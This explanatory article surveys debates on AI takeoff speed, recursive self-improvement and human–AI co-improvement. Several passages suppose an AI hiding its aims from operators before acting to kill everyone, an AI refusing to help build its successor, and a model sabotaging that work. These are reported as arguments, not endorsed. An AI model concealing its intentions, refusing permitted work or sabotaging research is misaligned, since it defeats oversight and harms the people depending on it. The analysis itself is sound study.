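# Gradual human-AI co-improvement or sudden takeoff: how AI capabilities are likely to grow

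## What do gradual and sudden takeoff mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability. The idea dates to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Until recently, nobody could check this, because no machine did a meaningful share of AI research. AI systems now write much of the code at some of the companies that build them, run experiments and help analyse the results.

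People who study takeoff disagree about what happens as that share grows. In a gradual takeoff, capability rises over years without a sharp break, while humans do less and less of the research. In a sudden takeoff, gains that would have taken years arrive within months or less.

### How a frontier model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as the newest versions of Claude or GPT. It is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a company adjusts during training, first until the network predicts text well and then until it carries out tasks well. The company can get a better model by using more computing power for training, or by finding methods that produce a more capable model with the same computing power. Researchers call the quality of these methods algorithmic efficiency, and define it as the inverse of the computing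 power needed to train a model to a given level. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) calls the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute", so ten times the computing power with methods ten times as efficient counts as a hundredfold increase.

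The research part is finding better methods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. She collects the data, writes the code, trains a few small models on different mixes, watches the runs for failures and compares the results. If the change helps, it goes into the next big training run. The trial runs use experiment compute, which is separate from the computing power for the final training. A laboratory with many ideas and few spare chips has to choose which ideas to try.

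AI can do some of these steps much better than others, and coding is the furthest along. Fortune (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its codebase. Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, though that doesn't mean they do eight times as much research. AI systems also help with analysis by plotting results and spotting patterns across runs. They could in principle monitor large training runs too, but Chan and colleagues found little data on how well that works.

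The evidence on how well AI systems judge and generate research ideas is mixed. Chan and colleagues point to an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. But picking the better of two ideas is easier than having a good one, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, found that AI-generated ideas often get worse once somebody implements them. According to the same survey, fully automated systems can produce a research paper for as little as $15, but their papers don't yet consistently meet the standard of the major conferences and journals. Another survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), coded 26 systems by the stages of research they automate. Systems commonly ran experiments and analysed them. Far fewer automated the step that matters most for takeoff, which is using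 the results of one experiment to shape the next without a person in between.

### Four questions in one phrase

People usually ask whether takeoff will be "fast" or "slow", but that combines at least four questions. Will progress jump at some point, producing a system far ahead of everything that came just before it? How long will takeoff last? How much of the work will people still do during it? Will one project pull ahead of the rest, or will many advance together? The textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA similarly distinguishes continuity, speed, polarity (one leading project or many) and homogeneity (how alike the AI systems are).

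The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A new training method might improve the next model by five ordinary years' worth of progress, after which growth returns to its old pace. That would be a break in the trend but not a lasting increase in speed. All the leading laboratories might also accelerate together, so that progress is fast but none of them pulls ahead. The human share of the research could even fall close to zero while progress continues at its old rate, if AI researchers turn out cheaper than people but the remaining problems are harder. In co-improvement, by contrast, people and AI systems do the research together and make each other more capable, and this too could be quick or slow.

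The most common confusion is between continuous growth and slow growth. Suppose some measure of capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take a little over 23 months. The next five, another 32-fold gain, take about three weeks. This growth is continuous because capability passes through every level on the way up, but I doubt anyone living through it would call it gradual.

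### Three definitions

The best-known definitions of takeoff use different start and end points. Kokotajlo sets out two of them in a note for the research group AI Impacts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects weaker but already very useful systems to come first, proposed a test based on the world economy. Davidson counts the years between two levels of automation.

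| Definition | What it tracks | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Decades or centuries | Minutes to days (months or years count as "moderate") |
| Christiano | Doublings of world output | A complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling | The one-year doubling comes first |
| Davidson | Time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100% | No cut-off: the answer is a number of years | No cut-off |

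Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while the world economy normally grows by around 3%. Kokotajlo checked whether a fast takeoff in this sense would be unprecedented. He looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled within a period four times as long. He found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC, and more likely than not another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The records for the earlier period are thin, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that such a break is possible.

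World output can hide what the technology is doing. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI part starts at a thousandth of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third, and more than quintuples in the fourth, even though the AI part grows at a constant rate. By Christiano's test this is still a fast takeoff, because the first one-year doubling begins when output is less than a fifth above its starting level.

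Davidson avoids this by asking what AI could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. He weights each cognitive task by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable, if organisations could make the necessary changes within a year of making them a priority, and if there is enough computing power to run AI in place of all the people who do it. He admits the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. At 5%, a single success such as automated driving could be enough to reach the threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He deliberately starts earlier than Bostrom because he thinks the real disagreement is about the period before human-level AI. The label depends heavily on which interval is measured. Davidson's best guess was about three years for his interval and less than one year from human-level AI to superintelligence,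 which would probably count as "moderate" in Bostrom's scheme.

### Self-improvement, acceleration and explosion

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to make better AI systems, which then help more. Cunningham and colleagues note that some people use the term more broadly, for any technology that helps to improve itself, which would cover almost every technology in history. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

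Self-sustaining acceleration is a narrower idea, which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI progress that speeds up through the contribution of AI alone, with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. The condition matters because AI companies have been adding both, which can speed up progress without any help from AI. The acceleration can be small. Progress that rose from 10% a year to 11% and then 12% with those inputs held fixed would qualify, and the acceleration could stop when some input ran short.

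An intelligence explosion is an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, describes economic models with this result in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Cunningham and colleagues define it more strictly, as capability going to infinity in finite time. The example of shrinking doublings meets this definition because its infinitely many doublings take only 24 months in total. A physical system couldn't follow that curve to the end, but it could follow it for long enough to matter.

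Full automation of AI research doesn't by definition imply either of the last two. Good's argument is missing a step here. In a laboratory with no human researchers, every doubling of capability might make the AI researchers twice as productive but the next doubling four times as hard. Each doubling would then take twice as long as the last, and progress would slow down. The AI researchers might also spend their time waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish automation from automatability. AI might be able to match human researchers at equal cost while companies still employ people, because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly.

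Research could also speed up substantially before AI can do all of it. METR (2026) criticized a risk report that Anthropic published in February, partly because the company's argument overlooked this possibility. The criticism seems right, since a laboratory that still needs people for a tenth of the work could move much faster than one that needs them for everything.

### Two ways to measure capability

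Showing that progress is speeding up requires a scale that works for both old and new models, and two such scales are often used.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI gives each model, based on its results across many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Epoch estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, using the models that have taken several tests to link one test to another. This puts a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 on the same scale even if they have no test in common. A plain average wouldn't work because different models have taken different tests, and an easy test stops separating strong models once they all get nearly everything right. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, so a score of 150 doesn't mean twice the capability of 75. People mostly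 look at the number of points gained per year. It is hard to say whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much real-world ability as a point lower down, so a straight line on the ECI is compatible with real-world ability growing at either a steady or a changing rate. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues put it at 1 hour and 10 minutes for the most advanced model at the time. That is how long the tasks take people, not how long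 the model works, and it doesn't mean the model can do every job that takes a person an hour. The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. In 2026, after adding longer tasks and dropping some flawed ones, METR estimated considerably faster growth.

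Cunningham and colleagues warn that both measures have flaws. The measures also relate mainly to continuity and speed. A model's score doesn't show how much of the research behind it was done by people, so that information has to come from inside the laboratories.

### Why the difference matters

The most obvious thing at stake is warning time. Governments and other institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and Chan and colleagues point out that this process may not speed up along with AI. Workers could lose jobs faster than they can retrain, and officials in a hurry could pass rules that are too broad or that nobody can enforce. (Faster progress might also frighten governments into acting sooner. It's hard to know which effect would win.)

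Developers also need time to learn from their mistakes. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Today a developer that discovers one can fix it in the next version. In a fast takeoff, the developer might have to prevent every jailbreak before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready. Catching mistakes also depends on how much of the research people still do. Chan and colleagues argue that people who no longer do the research themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Automated researchers can also produce more code and decisions than anyone can review. However, AI systems leave extensive logs, and AI tools can help with the checking.

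Power could also become more concentrated. A company that needs far fewer researchers has far fewer people who could object to what it is doing, so a handful of executives could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities. Faster progress makes this worse by making a short lead more valuable. If five years of progress at the normal pace fit into three months, a project three months ahead of its rivals would have five years' worth of better technology.

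A slow takeoff could still end badly. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well but not unambiguously safer, partly because very capable AI would have upended the economy, and probably much of society, before superhuman systems arrived.

The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that the distinction deserves so much attention. If some threshold of capability sets off an intelligence explosion, he argues, then slowing AI progress only delays it, perhaps from 2028 to 2030. Preventing it would take a complete halt, which he thinks nobody could organise. More importantly, he doesn't see why an explosion would be clearly more dangerous than current progress. In about three years AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving mathematical problems that nobody had been able to solve,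 and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. Even at the present pace, he expects AI to become superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years. He also doubts that smooth progress in capability would produce smooth economic change, since businesses tend to adopt a technology quickly once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself.

Smith argues persuasively that if progress on the current trend leads to superhuman AI fairly soon, evidence against an explosion is not much comfort, and "gradual" does not mean "nothing to worry about." His argument is weaker on how much the speed of progress matters. A few years at the present pace would produce several generations of models, with time to study and repair the failures of each, whereas an explosion could squeeze those generations into a few months. Two extra years might also be worth more than he allows, if developers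 and governments used them well.

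## Why might AI capabilities jump suddenly?

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion needs only two premises: an ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, outdo any human at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is an intellectual activity. But these premises don't establish how fast the explosion would happen, or whether progress would stall as improvements became harder to find.

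Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is the best-known advocate of the sudden view, tried to fill this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much smarter a mind becomes when it works on improving itself. If each improvement makes a bigger one possible, growth accelerates. His evidence came from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, so natural selection apparently kept favoring bigger brains. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the returns to better minds don't fall off steeply. An AI that designs AI could also use its added intelligence to speed up its search for further improvements, which evolution couldn't do with smarter brains.

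Yudkowsky gives a simpler illustration in a long argument with Paul Christiano about takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons releases the next, and the multiplication factor is the number of new neutrons per old one. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons, 10,000 generations later it has about 45 with a factor of 0.999 and about 22 billion with a factor of 1.001. A tiny change in the design makes an enormous difference to the output. Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement works the same way, and that AI might be mediocre at it for only a month, or even an hour, before becoming great at it.

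Christiano replies that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will still come first. The reactor analogy doesn't show how long that stage lasts. The speed at which neutrons multiply depends on the length of a generation, which is a fraction of a second in a reactor. In AI research, a generation can include months of experiments and a long training run, and a self-improvement loop that is only just above the threshold grows slowly at first. The argument needs figures for the returns to research and the length of each cycle, which the analogy doesn't provide.

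### Humans and chimpanzees

AI capabilities could also jump while people are still doing all the research. The usual evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is only three or four times as big as a chimpanzee's, and evolution had little time to redesign it, yet only humans build anything like nuclear power stations. So a modest change to a mind can bring a huge range of abilities all at once, and AI developers might make such a change too.

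Yudkowsky emphasises that evolution selected directly for few of humans' technological abilities. Brains that evolved to chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit other humans turned out to be good enough for chemistry and metallurgy. If intelligence improved smoothly, he argues, we would expect to see chimpanzees building spaceships that get 10% of the way to the Moon.

Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and traits that a process isn't selecting for can change abruptly. AI companies want useful systems, so he expects usefulness to improve in smaller steps. If general intelligence is very valuable, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, and the first general systems will be weak.

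Yudkowsky agrees that the curve should look somewhat different when people are aiming for generality, and that the first general AI will plausibly be less sophisticated than a human. But he insists that we can still learn something about minds from the comparison. Evolution made the leap by adding relatively few genes to a chimpanzee-like animal, so he concludes that a small change with very large effects must exist. He also warns that a weak but general AI might not stay weak for long once its developers give it a hundred times as much computing power.

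The disagreement is then about how AI developers search. In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, one participant accepts that such changes existed and asks whether humans would fail to find their equivalents in AI. If developers try every simple, powerful change as soon as they can, no large one will be left to discover late. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, ends up only slightly more favourable to a very fast takeoff.

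The comparison is also weak because the first humans may not have done much better than other apes. Much of today's gap comes from knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of generations. Language models get a large part of that knowledge from their training data, so they may already have had some of the leap that culture gave to humans. This leaves only the possibility that a better way of learning could cause a sudden jump.

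### A missing insight

General intelligence may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. If so, AI would remain well below human level in some important respect, however much people refined existing methods, until somebody found that idea and capabilities jumped.

One version of this argument comes from computer science, where a new method can change how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Sorting a list of a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting method needs about 20 million, or 25,000 times fewer. If AI developers are now solving some crucial problem with a similarly inefficient method, a better one could produce a sudden gain. However, when this idea came up in the discussion of Christiano's work, its proponent could offer only a niche example from his own unpublished research. Such big gains are also less likely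 in problems that many people have already worked on, because somebody has usually found them.

Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, used mostly existing techniques but broke the trend in Go-playing ability. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shocked specialists who had already been surprised by its predecessor. Christiano thinks that past AI applications are the closest analogies to general AI, and that they owed relatively little to single insights. Yudkowsky offers the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as a counterexample. These cases show that putting existing pieces together can produce a jump in one field, but it is less clear that we can learn much from them about a jump in every field at once.

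Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has a more specific idea of what might be missing. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he argued that language models get most of their ability from imitation. They learn from tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data, and in familiar situations they do what people usually did next. He thinks the human brain gets its power from reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and from planning with an internal model of the world. In his view, this is why people can invent science and technology from scratch, while language models do worse the further a task is from anything in their training data.

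Byrnes expects somebody eventually to reverse-engineer or reinvent the brain's way of learning. Such an AI would have to develop human-level understanding without copying people, so it might look unimpressive for most of that time. But there would be no reason for its progress to slow at human level. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and needed very little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. He has guessed that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence might need no more than about 30 person-years of research, which a small team could do in a few years or a large one in months.

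The best reply to this argument also comes from the history of these games. Computers took many years to progress from weak human play to champion level, and programs that used human games and rules of thumb played quite well before AlphaZero existed. Developers of brain-like AI would likewise have a reason to add imitation to an early version, since it would give them something useful to sell sooner. Capability would then rise earlier and less abruptly than Byrnes expects. Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau, but now says only that they will never match the brain in certain respects. When Shapira pressed him, he admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how much they can do. None of this rules out a different kind of AI, but a new method now has to compete with systems that are already very capable.

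### Hardware already in place

A better algorithm could run immediately on millions of existing chips, whereas new chips need factories, which take years to build. So the more chips there are when somebody finds the algorithm, the bigger the jump in capabilities could be. Yudkowsky points out that humans had no equivalent way to expand their brains. Once developers have a working artificial brain, they could make it a hundred times as large by using a hundred times as many chips, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a person's.

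Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies this to automated research. AI systems could become much more capable through software improvements alone, without waiting for new hardware. Soon after AI can do all of AI research, its developers could also run an enormous number of automated researchers on existing hardware.

But companies already use those chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers, so a new algorithm adds only as much as it improves on the old ones. Cunningham and colleagues reported that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, an algorithm that was a hundred times better would deliver about five years of progress at once. That would be a sudden jump, but it would require an unusually large discovery, and having many chips doesn't make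 such a discovery more likely.

### Does a slightly worse version come first?

The argument for gradual growth also has a long history. The economist Robin Hanson made it in 2008, when he debated Yudkowsky on the blog they then shared. Hanson saw intelligence as a messy collection of parts, which many groups would improve bit by bit while trading and copying each other's ideas. He did not expect a single team to invent general AI at a particular time and place and leave everybody else behind.

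*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. But his general argument doesn't depend on uploads. The success of large language models counts against the idea that every ability needs its own machinery, although the existence of several competing companies with similar models fits his view fairly well.

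Christiano took over as the main defender of the gradual side. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he observes that people usually work out how to make a slightly worse version of something before they make the best version. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the economy and give its owners great military power. People would see this coming and invest heavily. The world would therefore already be changing very fast by the time anybody built the incredibly intelligent one.

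Christiano's argument against a jump is economic. Suppose somebody is willing to spend a billion dollars to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano thinks it would almost certainly have been worthwhile, six months earlier, for somebody to spend half a billion on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and to earn extraordinary profits for those six months. A jump would require everybody to miss that opportunity.

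Yudkowsky accepts that there is always some precursor, but he denies that a system with 95% of the technology has close to 95% of the effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also thinks AI's effects depend on thresholds in the world. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait until it was certain it could hide everything before acting. Similarly, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little practical difference if approval still takes months.

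As a result, the two men expect the economy to grow very differently. Christiano expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep growth at about 5% a year until an AI is powerful enough to bypass both, and then expects it to kill everybody.

Yudkowsky is right that steady progress in technology can have sudden effects, but several of his examples show only sudden effects, which are compatible with smoothly rising ability. The vaccine designer gets steadily faster while the approval process hides the improvement. Bitcoin's early dominance doesn't show that nobody else could have made a working cryptocurrency, since people want to use the same money as everyone else. Christiano's argument is stronger on capability, and the past few years fit it well so far, because companies have released and sold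 a long series of imperfect systems. His argument is weaker on how much warning those systems provide, since a precursor that appears six months early is only useful to people who can respond within six months.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement into a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any year from 2022 to 2025. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, but neither had solved the hardest one. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought that this didn't yet meet the exact terms but was "pretty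 close" to a win for Yudkowsky.

Even a clear win would be only modest evidence. If one forecaster gives an event twice the probability that another does, and it happens, the odds shift towards the first by a factor of two. The medal also didn't require a sudden leap in ability, although progress was faster than Christiano had forecast. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than problems that AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved.

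### How often do technologies jump?

Both sides were citing inventions that suited them, so AI Impacts searched for jumps more systematically. In a study it expanded in 2020, the group examined nearly 40 technological trends, including the height of the tallest structures, the length of the longest bridges and the power of explosives relative to their weight. It found many of its cases by asking where jumps might have occurred, so the sample overrepresents technologies that had jumps.

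For each trend, the researchers calculated how many years it would have taken to reach the new level at the earlier rate of progress. If the record for the longest bridge had been growing by five metres a year and a new bridge beat it by 500 metres, that would be a jump of 100 years. They included jumps of at least ten years and called those of more than a century "large". They also checked whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make the comparison meaningful.

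Ten events passed both tests. Each broke from a clear trend by making more than a century of progress at once. The first nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosives. New York's George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, nearly doubled the length of the longest span, and its engineers had a new theory of bridge design. So an insight can produce a large jump, as Yudkowsky says, but some of the other jumps happened mainly because someone decided to build something unusually big.

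The ten cases show that large jumps happen. They are also rare, since the researchers were looking for jumps and found only ten, even though many of the trends cover centuries. These figures don't give the probability of a jump in AI, because the trends weren't a random sample and none of them measured anything as broad as intelligence. The study also provides little evidence about feedback loops, since a record-breaking bridge didn't help engineers design the next one faster.

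Measuring jumps in years of progress is also a problem because AI improves much more in a year than bridges do. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5 times a year, a 100-year jump would multiply it by an absurd amount, roughly 1 followed by 40 zeros. A five-year jump would multiply it by about 100 and could change the world, but it would fall below the study's ten-year minimum. The rarity of 100-year jumps is therefore weak evidence against the much smaller ones that matter here.

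### Mathematics as a preview

A closer comparison is AI's own rapid improvement at mathematics, which Patel (2026) describes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems in a high school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously attempted. That autumn OpenAI announced that a model had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

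Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and science, expects the same thing to happen in AI research. AI improves quickly at work where it can practise thousands of times and check its answers. Much of AI research is like this, because laboratories can test whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter. He now thinks that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months. Each automated researcher might then do about 50 times as much in a week as a person, because it works faster and doesn't stop for nights and weekends. A single year could then bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

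The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proofs are only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel answers that a model solved a Millennium problem without those abilities. He adds that they matter less in AI research, where a long list of small, tested improvements is valuable even if nobody understands why they work. He cites a friend, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because the key ideas were already in circulation. A tireless AI that knows the whole literature might find many more useful combinations of existing ideas.

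How far the analogy holds depends largely on how much time and computing power it takes to check a result. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language quickly and conclusively, using little computing power. But a laboratory has to train models on a new mix of training data to find out whether it works. Small trial runs need fairly little computing power, but an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one, and a full-scale test can occupy a great many chips. An automated researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person still has to wait for the run to finish.

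In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to a reader, Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work in building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can pursue without cheating. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others would be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods that succeed on a narrow test often work widely. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

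This answers part of Wu's complaint well. A laboratory doesn't need a perfect measure of intelligence if improvements on simple tests carry over to other tasks. But people only noticed afterwards that the transformer's improvements had carried over, and somebody still has to guess which of many promising results will do the same. Some of Patel's proposed tests would also be expensive. Each attempt at the general relativity test, for example, means training a new model from scratch.

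Broader scientific ideas can take far longer to check. In *Terence Tao*, his introduction to an interview with the mathematician, Patel gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of the solar system made worse predictions than the one it eventually replaced. Anyone judging theories by accuracy alone would have rejected it. If AI research needs a new idea of that sort, quick tests might reject it too.

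The analogy is therefore most convincing for well-defined work such as making training code faster or filtering data, which is a large part of AI research. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. The main improvements in data came from filtering it and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

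An AI's skill in one field may still not carry over to everything else. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, whether an AI that could win IMO gold could do anything a person can. Sanderson correctly predicted that IMO gold would be just another benchmark. Patel says a model that can solve a Millennium problem still can't do his video editor's job.

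The history of AI mathematics is also mixed evidence for the sudden view. Models reached the school, olympiad and research levels in order, with months or a year between them, so there was no single leap from useless to superhuman. But the whole climb took only about three years. This history also weakens Byrnes's claim that language models struggle with anything really new, at least in a field where they can check their work. If AI research followed the same path, Christiano would be right about the precursors, but people would have very little time to use them.

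### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Many accounts of AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People worry that a more capable AI might have goals that conflict with theirs and be impossible to stop. Salib argues that an AI considering building a more capable successor should have the same worry.

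Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The new AI starts to dismantle the old one's hardware, and the old one can't stop it. Copying the original goal into the successor wouldn't necessarily help. If each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two are competitors. Even a successor with the same programmed goal might learn to care about something else during training, just as natural selection favoured people who had many descendants but produced people who care about food and sex.

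According to Salib, whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, understanding the risk of doing so, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. He thinks understanding the risk will come first because it is easiest. Most people can follow the argument, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody knows how to guarantee a successor's goals. An AI that gained the abilities in that order would refuse to improve itself until it could make sure that its successor shared its goals. Salib also argues that AIs could cooperate more easily than humans can to avoid an arms race among themselves. He predicts that progress will level off for a time near human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

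That condition is the problem, because today a company decides to build the next model, gives AI systems some of the work, and trains the result. The AI that writes the code doesn't need to want a successor any more than an engineer needs to want the product she is working on. If a model refused to help, the company could retrain it, use another model or go back to human engineers. Salib also accepts that humans might build superintelligent AI without AI's help. His argument would matter more if AI systems came to run the research with little supervision. A model with its own goals might then deliberately do bad work on its successor, and the company would have to notice the sabotage.

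## How would humans and AI improve systems together?

Companies still decide when to build the next model and how much of the research to hand over to AI. They could try to remove people from the work as soon as possible, or they could aim for co-improvement by building AI systems that are good at doing research with people. People discuss co-improvement both as a goal and as a forecast, and the two are easy to confuse. Someone who wants people to stay in AI research may still expect companies to push them out, and someone who favors full automation may expect to need human researchers for decades.

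### Co-improvement as a goal

In December 2025, Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, proposed human-AI co-improvement as a goal in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They object to how the field pursues self-improving AI, in which people build a system that then improves itself without them. They want people to keep working with the system after building it. The AI would help researchers understand more and work better, and the researchers would use this to build better AI. Weston and Foerster call the end point "co-superintelligence", meaning that AI also raises people's own abilities beyond today's level.

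Weston and Foerster doubt that ordinary progress will make models good research partners. Models became good at coding because companies worked hard to train them for it, and Weston and Foerster want a similar effort for collaboration. Developers would create benchmarks that measure how well a model works with a researcher, then look for training data and methods that raise the scores.

They list what such a model should be able to do at each stage of research. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. The AI would first help her define the problem by examining the current model's failures, checking published work and suggesting untried directions. Together they would decide what a good result looks like and build a benchmark for it. They would then brainstorm methods and plan experiments, including ablations, which leave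 out one ingredient at a time to find out which ones matter. Both would write code and run the experiments. Afterwards the AI could read thousands of individual answers, far more than she could, and look for patterns in the mistakes.

The list also covers computing infrastructure, writing up results, using them in products, and helping groups of people debate a problem and agree on what to do. In a separate entry on safety, people and AI would jointly develop alignment methods and written principles for how a model should behave, and test both like any other research idea. Throughout, Weston and Foerster want better research rather than simply more papers, so a fully automated system that produces a paper for $15 is close to the opposite of what they have in mind.

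### Is collaboration faster and safer?

Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI working together will reach the next big advance in AI sooner than either would alone. Some of the biggest past advances combined new data with a new method. For example, AlexNet, a neural network, learned from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. More recently, developers combined collections of problems that have checkable answers with a way of training models to reason through them. Each advance took people a great deal of work and many dead ends, so anything that makes researchers better should bring the next one sooner. AI could help because its strengths currently differ from people's, but it can't yet do all the research alone.

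The history supports only part of this. It shows that finding a new approach is slow, but people made most of those discoveries without an AI partner, so it can't show that a mixed team would beat an autonomous system. Weston and Foerster report no experiments of their own. A proper test would give the same research problems and computing power to people with AI, AI alone and people alone. Weston and Foerster's best-supported claim is more modest, that models improve at skills developers train them on. Even for that claim, coding is a favourable example, because programs, like formal proofs, are much quicker to check than research ideas.

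The speed advantage may also be temporary, since Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. Similarly, teams of people and computers could beat the best chess programs in the mid-2000s, but the programs later became so strong that a human partner rarely helped.

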